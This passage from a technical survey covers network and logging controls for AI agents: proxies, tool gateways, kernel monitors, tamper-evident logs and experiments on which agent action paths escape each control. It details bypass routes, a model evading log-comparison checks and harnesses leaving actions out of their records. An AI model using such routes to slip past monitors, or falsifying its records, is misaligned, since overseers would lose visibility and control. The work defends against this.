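Next, the proxy replaces the placeholder in the script's request with the real key, which it takes from a store that the agent cannot reach. In the Hermes design, the container holds a meaningless placeholder under the name that programs expect for the key, so existing software works unchanged. Claude Code has a similar feature, but it requires an experimental setting that makes its proxy decrypt traffic. If that setting is off, the placeholder reaches the service unchanged and the login fails, but the real key does not leak.

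The operator has to decide which hosts may receive each key. In Claude Code, each credential can have its own list of hosts. Without such a list, the proxy will insert the real value into requests to any allowed domain, so the key for the exchange-rate service could reach the issue tracker. Inserting the key at the proxy also doesn't stop the agent from using it. An injected instruction to run up charges at the exchange-rate service would still work with the placeholder, because the proxy supplies the key for every request that its rules allow.

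Substitution is harder with some services, such as Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which requires the sender to calculate a signature from the request and the secret key. If a program calculates the signature from a placeholder, swapping in the real key afterwards does not correct it. Claude Code's proxy calculates a new signature with the real key, but it cannot do this for certain streamed uploads and pre-signed links, which it refuses by default. Nous Research's proxy does not handle signed requests, so if an agent needs AWS, its container holds the real keys. The software issues a warning about this but starts anyway.

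Finally, the proxy forwards the request and receives the reply. V7's proxy also reads replies, for example to record how much of a model service each customer has used. Replies matter for security too, because they may contain injected instructions. *Kairos* describes a monitor that records where incoming values came from and uses that record to judge later requests. If the Hermes proxy refuses a request, it returns an error that names the blocked host, so the agent can report the block instead of treating it as a network fault.

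### The path of a tool call

To post the comment, the agent produces a call such as "create comment" instead of writing a web request. The call's arguments are the repository, the issue number and the text. If the developer has registered a gateway as the agent's MCP server, the harness sends the call there.

*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira handles such a call. The agent sends a gateway key and the name of a profile, which determines the tools the agent may use. The gateway checks the key, which belongs to a particular customer and role, then checks whether the profile permits the tool. If the tool is permitted, the gateway takes the real password for the issue tracker from an encrypted store and attaches it to the outgoing call. Otherwise, the gateway returns an error and logs the attempt, and the tool server never receives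 the call.

The gateway also shows each agent only the tools it may use, and it checks permission again on every call because a model can name a tool it was never offered, perhaps after reading about it in an injected instruction. The operator has to tie each key to one profile, since otherwise whoever holds the key can choose the profile.

If the gateway checked only the tool's name, the agent could comment on a stranger's project. To prevent that, the gateway must also check the repository argument against a rule. That rule is easy to write because the argument has a name and a fixed meaning, but a rule for the text of the comment is much harder to write.

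The gateway can also record on whose behalf the agent acted. An ordinary log might show that the agent's account posted a comment at 14:03. Suppose the developer has given the same agent two tasks, fixing the prices and drafting release notes, and both involve reading the repository and posting to the tracker. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) calls each such grant of authority a delegation, and proves that logs and traces cannot in general show which delegation an action belonged to, even if they record which action led to which.

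If a log's entries do not mention delegations, the log cannot show which of the two tasks each entry belongs to, because it would be identical however the entries were assigned. Timing may suggest an answer, but an agent can switch between tasks within seconds. Session numbers are not enough either, because one delegation can produce several sessions when the agent retries a step or starts sub-agents to do part of the work.

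Mishra and Sharad propose that the gateway attach a delegation record to each tool call as it happens. When the developer assigns a task, the gateway creates an identifier tied to the developer's authenticated identity and adds it to every tool call for that task. If a sub-agent receives its own delegation, the record links it to the original one. The gateway also translates each tool's vocabulary into a few common verbs: read, write, share and invoke. For the comment, the record might contain the developer, the agent, the price-fixing task, the verb "share" and the issue tracker as the target, but it does not need to contain the comment's text.

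With these records, an investigator can retrieve everything sent outside the company under the price-fixing task, across all tools. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway marks it as unbound instead of leaving the field empty, since an empty field could also mean that data was lost. The gateway has to create the identifiers itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise record its actions under someone else's task.

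The record shows whose authority the agent used, but not whether that person wanted the action. If a prompt injection caused the comment, it would still appear under the price-fixing task like any other comment. An action that bypasses the gateway isn't recorded, and Mishra and Sharad rely on other controls to make agents use the gateway.

### The tool server's own connections

After these checks, the gateway passes the call to the tool server, which contacts the issue tracker over its own connection. The gateway does not observe this connection, so it relies on the server's report of what happened. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks a code change as described but also deletes a system file. Neither the call nor the result reveals the deletion. Similarly, a malicious tool server could post the comment and also send a copy to someone else.

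Not every gateway controls the outside connections its tool servers make. *Wirken* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway that connects messaging apps to agents. It runs shell commands in a container with no network access, but its tool servers still make their own outside connections. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent's container has only firewalled internet access, and a gateway in a separate, trusted container starts the tool servers. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* includes an example of a tool server restricted to a list of allowed domains.

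The issue tracker's tool server would need only one allowed destination, the tracker itself. That makes the server easier to confine than the agent, which also needs to reach a package registry and an exchange-rate service. If another company runs the tool server, the developer can limit only what the agent sends to it.

The language model is usually an outside service too. The harness sends it the task, the contents of files and the results of tool calls, so this connection may carry more of the company's data than any other. GitHub routes it through a separate proxy, and Tuskira's gateway can also handle it. The monitor in *Kairos* decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it pass, on the assumption that the model provider is not working with the attacker. Recording the traffic creates a new store of sensitive data. Tuskira's demonstration set-up records the text of requests and replies,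 including any code, up to about a megabyte each, unless the operator turns this off.

### Bytes and named operations

A proxy handles bytes and destinations, while a gateway handles named operations and arguments. In the table, the tool server runs behind the proxy.

| Event | Proxy that checks hostnames | Proxy that decrypts | Tool gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's script fetches an exchange rate | Name of the service's host | Method, path and body | A call to run a script |
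| The tool server posts the comment | Name of the tracker's host | Method, path and body | "Create comment", with repository, issue and text |
| The tool server sends a copy elsewhere | Name of the other host | Method, path and body | Nothing |
| The agent acts for a particular developer | Only a token, if the design uses one | Only a token, if the design uses one | Developer and task, if it keeps delegation records |

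*Kairos* calls the loss of meaning at the network level a semantic gap. A gateway can easily enforce a rule that the agent may comment only on the shop's own project. To enforce the same rule, a proxy needs code that recognizes a comment among the tracker's web requests and identifies its project. Someone has to write this code for each service and update it when the service changes. But the gateway misses what scripts and tool servers send directly, so *Kairos* treats the two kinds of checkpoint as complementary.

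An auditor with both logs can also compare them. If the proxy recorded a request to the tracker and the gateway recorded no matching call, something other than an ordinary tool call produced the request. The comparison works best if the two logs share an identifier, such as the one in a delegation record. CNCF's design sends users' messages to the agent through the same proxy as the agent's outgoing requests, so an investigator can also match a request with the message that led to it.

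### Designs that delay the action

Most of these checkpoints decide immediately, using fixed rules. Two research systems from late 2026 instead hold an action while a slower judge reviews it.

Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer checks system calls, the requests a program makes when it needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The kernel, the core of the operating system, holds each relevant call until AgentBouncer allows or blocks it. This would expose the hidden deletion in the earlier example, because the tool can't delete the file without making a system call.

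Even a simple command makes a large number of system calls, so AgentBouncer tries to settle most of them without a language model. It first looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run. If there is none, it checks a preset list, which by default contains 60 permissions for routine operations such as reading shared software libraries. It then checks whether the model has already approved a whole folder or part of a website that covers the request. If all three lookups fail, it sends the request to the model, which Joos and Pradel call the arbiter.

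The arbiter receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for that call and the operation to be judged. It assesses how necessary and how safe the operation is. It refuses anything unsafe, however necessary, and allows anything clearly safe. Between these extremes, the less necessary an operation seems, the more certain the arbiter must be that it is safe. For example, it should let an agent change the user's shell settings if that is the task, but not if the user only asked for an update to a project's documentation. A refused operation fails as if the program lacked permission. The tool can often continue with the rest of its work, and the agent receives a summary of what AgentBouncer refused.

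When a program opens a network connection, the system call contains only an IP address and a port. AgentBouncer therefore blocks every outside connection except the one to its own decrypting proxy, which gives the arbiter the method, URL and body of each request. Decisions are reused to save time, so once the arbiter has approved all reading from one part of a website, it no longer examines which of those pages the agent requests. The arbiter also reads the agent's stated reason, which an attacker may have influenced by manipulating the agent.

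*Kairos* describes a monitor that can hold actions for longer, because it may not be clear until later whether an action was harmful. Suppose an outside guide tells the agent to install a small program that runs every time the agent saves a version of the code. The program may be a useful check, or it may be malicious. Refusing all such programs would disrupt normal work, but if the monitor allows this one immediately, the program may stay in the project even after someone discovers what it does.

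The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and its network traffic and changes to the project's files must pass through a monitor. The monitor refuses any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source and the destination is cleared to receive the data. It defers all other actions.

A deferred change to a file goes into a separate layer, which looks to the agent like the real project folder. A deferred request that would change something elsewhere, such as a request to post a comment, waits at the proxy while the agent receives a stand-in reply. A stand-in won't work for a request that fetches information, because the agent needs the actual reply, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it.

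The agent then keeps working, and later actions that may depend on the held ones join the same group. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time. It must settle the group before it can hold another action, before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine, and at the end of the task.

A separate judge then reviews the group and a record of what the agent has done since. By default the judge is a language model without tools, but it can also be a person or another policy program. If the judge approves, the monitor applies the file changes and sends the waiting request; otherwise, it discards both. In the example, the small program tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses the request outright, and the attempt gives the judge good reason to reject the program as well.

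The judge can release only actions that the policy deferred, so an attacker who persuades the judge cannot overturn a firm rule. If the judge's answer is unreadable, the monitor treats it as a refusal. The monitor cannot erase anything from the agent's context, which may still contain a success message for a comment that was never sent. It therefore notifies the agent of which actions did not take place.

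V7's proxy, AgentBouncer and the *Kairos* prototype all use mitmproxy, a free program for intercepting web traffic. A serious flaw in mitmproxy could affect all three, so two of them in series could fail for the same reason.

### Choices for the builder

Designers have to decide what happens if the checkpoint is unavailable. If a required component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without its sandbox. This keeps the tool usable on more machines, but a company that relies on the sandbox has to change a setting so that Claude Code exits instead. Unless this option is disabled, Claude Code may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, usually after the user or a reviewing model has checked it.

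Nous Research designed the Hermes proxy to fail closed. If the operator has turned it on but it is not running, the agent's container does not start. The container also does not start if its settings would override the proxy, according to Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals*. Wirken likewise does not run shell commands if its sandbox is unavailable. A firewall that accepts only the proxy's address also fails closed, because the agent has no route out when the proxy stops. GitHub Next identifies only one situation in which its design fails open, when someone with administrator rights on the host removes the firewall rules there.

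Builders also have to choose whether to allow traffic by host or by operation. A list of hosts is short and does not require decryption, but it is coarse, and the proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach unlisted sites, and recommends a decrypting proxy to anyone who needs a stronger guarantee. Rules about operations are narrower, but they require either decryption or a gateway, and someone has to maintain them for every service.

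Claude Code's auto mode can instead limit how long the agent can reach a host. The agent lists the hosts that a command needs, and the reviewing model considers them together with the command. Its approval applies only to that command and ends when the command finishes. The agent could then reach the package registry during the installation but not when it later reads customer records.

The rules offer little protection if the agent can change them, so Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from writing to most of its own settings files. If the user turns off file isolation, a command could edit those files to give itself wider access on the next run. A project's repository can also contain settings, possibly written by a stranger. Claude Code ignores some of these, including any that would make the proxy insert real passwords. Until version 2.1.285, however, any settings file could direct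 the sandbox's traffic to a replacement proxy on the same machine, and Claude Code's own domain rules do not apply to traffic sent that way.

Companies must also decide how much freedom developers should have. By default, Claude Code combines the administrator's list of allowed domains with the developer's, so a developer can add a site unless the administrator locks the list. In Codex, administrators can list the permission profiles users may select, which excludes all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions. An approval can also cover more people than the person giving it expects. In a shared Wirken channel, Pogorelec reports, one person's approval of certain actions covers everyone who writes there until it expires.

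All of these designs break some legitimate software. Some programs accept only one particular certificate, so the operator must either let their traffic through unread or do without them. Replies that arrive in pieces, as those from language models often do, cause subtler problems. When a service dropped the connection partway through a reply, V7's proxy used to close its side, which left the waiting program hanging. V7 now inserts an error message so that the program can stop cleanly. It also changed how its proxy detects connections that have silently died, because the Linux default takes about two hours.

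Programs that do not use web protocols are harder to handle. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database software cannot connect even to an allowed host, because it ignores the proxy settings. Traffic sent over UDP, a simpler protocol than the one most websites use, cannot leave the sandbox either. Codex can carry more kinds of traffic through SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, but Vaughan notes that Codex's limited mode turns SOCKS5 off. AgentBouncer also accepts SOCKS connections, but for non-web traffic its arbiter receives only the destination host and port.

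The usual remedy is to make an exception, as Claude Code does by letting users name commands that run outside the sandbox, such as a script that needs a database. The script then has the user's full access, and its traffic does not go through the proxy. If the script is in the project folder, the agent can edit it before running it, so Anthropic advises users to review the script and approve each run. Without that review, an exception meant for one database can let the agent reach any site on the internet unmonitored.

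## System designs: append-only logs

Proxies and gateways record what they allow and refuse, but investigators may not read those records until months later. By then an attacker, or an employee with something to hide, may have changed them. An append-only log accepts new entries, but no one can change or remove existing ones without detection. Most designs aim to make tampering obvious to anyone who checks, but do not prevent it.

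### From a plain file to a hash chain

In the simplest log, the proxy adds a line to a text file for each request. Suppose line 4,817 records the comment the agent posted on the issue tracker. Anyone who can write to the file can delete that line, and the remaining lines will look normal.

A hash chain exposes such changes. A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any data into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used SHA-256. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. In a chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

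hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry at position i, and ‖ means joining data end to end. If someone alters entry 4,817, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions from a separate machine, uses this construction for every login and tool decision. Haber and Stornetta introduced linked hashes in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to prevent a timestamping service from later inserting a backdated document.

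An intruder who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recompute every hash after it, which takes about a second for a million entries. Someone else therefore has to keep a copy of a recent hash. The system in *aiAuthZ* lets operators fetch the latest hash and store it elsewhere, so they can detect later changes to any entry up to that point.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a way to protect log entries on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The machine uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for each entry. It then replaces the key with its hash, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and erases the old one. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first key and can recalculate all the others. An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,000 finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash function to recover the keys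 needed to forge earlier entries. The intruder can still write anything in later entries. In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner accept the same limit for their log of agents' actions.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to work through every entry between it and a hash they trust. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, whereas the paper's own design needed three kilobytes.

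It is based on a Merkle tree. The logger hashes each entry to form a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root:

leaf = H(0 ‖ entry)

parent = H(1 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The 0 and 1, a refinement from later systems, prevent anyone from passing off a parent as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that a log contains a particular entry. Suppose a log has eight entries and an auditor, who already holds the root, wants this proof for entry 3. The logger supplies the entry and three hashes: the leaf for entry 4, the parent of entries 1 and 2, and the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the leaf for entry 4, then with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and finally with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log.

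The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A million entries need 20 levels (log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9), so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash. The auditor receives only hashes of the other entries, so the company can prove what one comment contained without handing over the rest of the log.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core in 2009, enough for about 15,000 agents that each make 10,000 requests a day.

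### Consistency proofs and witnesses

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree with a particular root, but a dishonest logger could later build a new tree from a different history. A consistency proof shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one.

In an example from Crosby and Wallach, the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The logger sends five hashes, which cover entries 1 and 2 together, entry 3, entry 4, entries 5 and 6 together, and entry 7. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all five. If both match, the first three entries are the same in both versions. For a log of a million entries, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes.

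The logger could also maintain two logs and show a different one to each reader. A customer might see a history without the comment while the auditor sees one with it, and both would receive valid proofs. Readers can detect this only by comparing roots, so Crosby and Wallach suggest that they exchange the roots they receive or that the logger publish each one. They also point out that tampering will go undetected if nobody ever examines the log.

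Outside witnesses can compare the log's roots. Each witness stores the last root it signed, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs only if the proof is valid. Readers then reject any root without enough signatures. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to be dishonest for readers to accept two conflicting roots, but the log can then tolerate only one witness being offline, instead of two.

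The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, which addresses a weakness in web encryption. A certificate authority may issue a site's certificate to an impostor, either by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of the authority. Public logs of certificates let the site's owner notice. RFC 6962 described the design in 2013. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, replaced it and has experimental status.

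*Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents. Unlike certificates, which are public, these actions often involve private data. But witnesses need only the hashes, so they can vouch for the log without seeing that data.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish roots on a public blockchain instead of relying on chosen witnesses. Their recorder groups events into batches, builds a Merkle tree for each, and chains the batches together. If Mₜ is the root for batch t, the recorder publishes

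Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

A missing batch breaks the chain. With 100 events in a batch, publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, or 23 cents a day for an agent that makes 10,000 requests a day. In tests on synthetic records, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork. An intruder could still rewrite events the recorder had not yet published, so smaller batches give more protection but cost more.

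Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest that parties who can agree on an outside log or timestamping service may prefer one to a blockchain. Someone other than the operator should hold the evidence. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log within the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

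### Unaltered, complete and true

Cryptography can show that nobody has altered an entry since its hash reached someone outside the operator's control, but not that the log is complete or that its entries are true.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that an agent's log alone cannot show that the log is complete. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and the agent's log lists three approved emails. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both cases, so no method that reads only this log can confirm the claim. Disproving the claim is easier, because a single unapproved email is enough if the record of approvals is complete.

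A hash chain does not reveal whether a record was false when it was written. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) modified a coding agent's harness so that it omitted the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and recorded an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified correctly in all 28, as one would expect, because the harness calculated the hashes from the false record.

A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) therefore goes beyond tamper evidence. It would require that omissions be detectable, that the system capture evidence as the agent acts, and that others be able to verify that evidence without the operator's cooperation. Bindschaedler and colleagues, by contrast, explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder protects only the events that reach it.

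### Recording before release

A checkpoint misses any action that takes another route. It can also lose log entries for requests it handled, depending on when it writes the entries.

The safest order is for the proxy to record each request before releasing it. The proxy writes the log entry, waits for the storage system to confirm it, and only then forwards the request. If the disk is full, the request waits or fails. On a best-effort path, the proxy tries to write the entry but forwards the request even if the write fails.

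If a proxy serves a thousand agents that each make 10,000 requests a day, it handles about 116 requests a second. If it saves its log entries every five seconds, a crash could erase the records of about 580 requests that have already gone out. An adversary who can crash the proxy or overload its log may be able to choose which records are lost.

*HTTP Egress Proxy*, documentation from the access-control software company Permit, describes a proxy for agents that logs each decision before the request reaches its destination. But it describes the audit trail as "best-effort", so an operator who needs complete records would have to find out whether a request can proceed when the log is unavailable.

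If the proxy records each request before sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves an entry for a request that was never sent. The proxy should therefore add a second entry when the reply arrives. If the second entry is missing, investigators know that the outcome is uncertain, which is better than having no record of the request.

This design reduces availability, because a broken log stops the agents' outside work. Logging usually adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for their full system, which publishes its roots in the background. Waiting for an outside witness to sign every request would take much longer. A practical compromise is to wait only for local storage and let witnesses sign in batches, though this leaves the newest entries less well protected.

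### Who writes the entry

In most agent software, the harness writes the only record of what it did. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. A harness's record can be wrong without malice. The unmodified harness of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, omitted tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs.

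Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals, while another flagged 85% of the altered copies and 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered copies.

Dai and colleagues had much more success with a second record. They placed a logging proxy between the harness and the model, recorded the processes and file changes in the agent's environment, and compared both with the harness's own record. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but these were not false alarms, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them.

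In those runs, the logging proxy was the agent's only network exit, and the harness could not bypass it. This is a good argument for a single exit, because one outside record can then cover all of the agent's network traffic. However, the evidence comes from short coding tasks and only a few harnesses. A model that knew the comparison rules and tried to evade them got 35 of 100 fabrications past the original version. A repaired version caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest records from one harness.

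A checkpoint can reliably record only what it observes. A proxy can log which bytes it sent to the issue tracker, but not whether the tracker published the comment. A gateway may also copy some fields from the agent, such as its stated reason for a call. Mishra and Sharad separate these from the fields the gateway determines itself and treat the agent's labels as untrusted hints. Approvals need the same care. In an example from Zhao, the agent's own chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no record of an approval.

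Routing all traffic through one checkpoint becomes a problem if an attacker takes it over. A compromised proxy can release a request without logging it, and the log's hash chain will still verify. Moving the log to a server under another administrator protects older entries but does not ensure that new ones are accurate. Only an independent record can reveal the omission, such as the issue tracker's list of comments or an outer firewall's count of connections. For traffic to the model, the provider's records can do this. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched the team's own record exactly.

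### What an entry should contain

Investigators need enough detail to work out what happened without asking the agent. A useful entry for the comment on the issue tracker might look like this.

| Field | Use in an investigation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Puts actions in order and exposes gaps | Entry 4,817, at 14:03:22 |
| Identity | Identifies the agent and its version | Coding agent, version 2.4 |
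| Delegation | Links the action to a person and a task | The developer's price-fixing task |
| Destination and operation | Shows where the data went and how | Issue tracker, "create comment" |
| Arguments or their hash | Identifies exactly what the agent sent | Project, issue number and hash of the text |
| Decision | Shows whether a rule or a person allowed it | Allowed by rule 12 |
| Policy version | Identifies the rules in force at the time | Version 31 |
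| Outcome | Shows whether the action succeeded | Comment created |

The policy version is easy to forget. If an agent comments on a public project and an administrator bans such comments a week later, a log entry without the policy version may look like evidence of a violation or a checkpoint failure. The action's arguments matter even more, since "send email" means little without the recipient. A draft IETF standard for agent identity lists seven minimum audit requirements, which another IETF draft summarizes. The requirements include the agent's identity, the action and the authorization decision, but Zhao notes that they omit arguments such as the recipient.

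Bindschaedler and colleagues also record the sources the agent consulted and the versions of its code, but leave out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy. Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In their tests, structured queries for particular safety checks and delegations returned only relevant entries, while a plain text search returned about one relevant result in 77 for the safety checks and one in 13 for the delegations.

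### Secrets and personal data in the log

The more source code, customer data and passwords a log contains, the more damage its theft can do. One simple precaution is to write the entry before the proxy replaces a placeholder with the real key, so the key never enters the log.

For other content, the log can hold a hash while an encrypted copy is kept in a separate store. If a confidential file later turns up on a public website, investigators can hash it and look for a match in the log. This works only for exact copies, since changing a single character produces a different hash.

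Hashing also does little to hide predictable data. The exchange-rate query discussed earlier had only 22,350 possible forms, so anyone with the log could quickly hash them all and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the system can add a long random value to the content before hashing it and keep that value with the encrypted copy.

Encryption also lets the operator disclose selected entries. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But the recorder derives these keys from a batch key, and anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch. Another IETF draft, for AI systems that cannot contact an outside witness, also separates the right to verify a record from the right to read it.

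To allow personal data to be deleted from a log that nobody may change, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content after a set period but keeps the entry, its hashes and the decision. The hash chain can still be verified, and the erasure is recorded as a new entry. If the design uses random values, the operator has to erase those too, or someone could still guess the content from its hash. The remaining data may also be personal, because an entry that links a named developer to an action at 14:03 describes that person's work.

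### Legal duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment and credit scoring, but a coding agent that fixes a shop's prices would normally fall outside the category. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 lists specific fields, such as the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

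Under Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, according to Flux Point Studios, a software company. If a company keeps its logs for only six months, it may still have a description of its system when a problem comes to light, but no record of what the system did.

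None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

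Article 12 does not mention hash chains or outside witnesses, and Zhao notes that it does not specify who should write the records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not be enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures arise from how people delegate tasks and exercise oversight. Technical standards may settle some of these details. Zhao reports that in September 2026 ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard, was awaiting approval.

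## Controlled experiments: which agent actions checkpoints see and stop

A checkpoint logs only the actions that reach it. To measure how many do, Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope, a test that runs the same actions past different controls and compares each control's records with the operating system's. Other experiments from 2026 tested whether checkpoints make good decisions about the actions that reach them.

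### Fifteen paths and eight placements

guardscope starts from a list of 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight arrangements of controls. One arrangement has no control at all. Three use a tool gateway: by itself, with a firewall that blocks direct outside connections, or with that firewall and all local tool servers routed through the gateway. Three work in the harness, using its own permission rules, those rules plus a gateway, or a policy engine that reads the arguments of each call. The last is a monitor in the operating system's kernel.

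The table gives the analysis of which paths each control would check. "Depends" means the answer varies with the set-up, and the harness column applies to all three harness arrangements.

| Path | Gateway for web-based tool servers | Gateway for all tool servers, plus firewall | Harness checks | Kernel monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that changes only the harness's memory | No | No | Yes | No |
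| File or network operation by the harness itself | No | No | No | Yes |
| Program that a tool call starts and waits for | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Background process that outlives the call | No | No | No | Yes |
| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a local helper program | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tool call over HTTP, the web's protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call through a pipe to a local server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
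| Tool call through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool call made from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
| Work handed to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler | No | No | No | Depends |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | No | Depends | No | Yes |
| MCP request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | No | Yes |
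| Request from a tool server back to the harness | No | No | No | Yes |

There is only one path that a gateway for web-based tool servers is certain to check. Adding the firewall prevents direct connections but does not make the gateway check more paths. Five paths escape every control above the kernel: the harness's own operations, background processes, local helpers, scheduled jobs and requests from tool servers. In theory, a kernel monitor checks 13 paths in any set-up.

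The list may be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues derived it from the routes that actions take in real harnesses and settled it in discussion with two AI models, with each side proposing paths and reviewing the other's.

### What the controls missed

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis with 15 actions: seven tool calls and eight that wrote files, started programs, read credentials or opened direct network connections. A script fed these actions to a real harness in a fixed order, so every control faced the same ones. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action to show that it was working.

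A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. If an action took effect and the control had recorded no decision on it, guardscope counted the control as bypassed.

The results matched the analysis for the paths the actions used. A gateway from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit produced decisions only for the HTTP tool calls. The firewall stopped both direct connections, and the kernel sensor confirmed this. The harness checks covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check.

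ActPlane, the kernel monitor tested, did much worse than the theory allows. It allowed six actions, stopped one forbidden program and missed eight actions: all seven tool calls and a message sent over UDP. A kernel monitor can in principle observe any operation that passes through the kernel, but only if its developers have attached a check to that kind of operation. ActPlane was also awkward to install, and loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers name.

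The counts were the same when a second harness ran behind the gateway, and for most arrangements they were the same on two types of processor. But the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table comes from analysis rather than measurement. No language model chose the actions, and nobody tried to defeat the controls. An action counted as "checked" if a control made a decision about it, even if that decision was wrong.

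### Coverage and meaning

The controls that cover the most paths have the least information about each action. A gateway receives the name and arguments of a tool call, and harness checks also have the session's context. A kernel monitor might record only that a certain process connected to a certain address. Its records do not show which tool call caused the connection, and they include activity from programs unrelated to the agent. The monitor therefore could not apply a rule about which project may receive comments.

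Stacking similar controls does not solve the problem. When Toyoda and colleagues put a gateway in front of a harness that already checked its tool calls, the combination gave more detail about some calls, such as request headers, but covered no additional paths in the tests, because both controls depended on the agent making a tool call.

Combining controls can still help. A firewall would block the direct connections that harness checks miss, and the table suggests that some gateways could check MCP requests that harness checks miss. A second control adds coverage when it sits on a different route, which is why Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining harness checks with kernel monitoring.

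None of the eight arrangements included a decrypting outbound proxy such as V7's. One would fall between the extremes, because it can read any program's web requests but not the tool calls behind them. Some missed actions matter more for egress than others. If a background process writes a local file unchecked, no data has left yet, and a firewall should still stop the process from opening an outside connection. Local helpers and schedulers are more worrying, since they may run outside the agent's environment and have their own connections.

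### Judging what a tool really does

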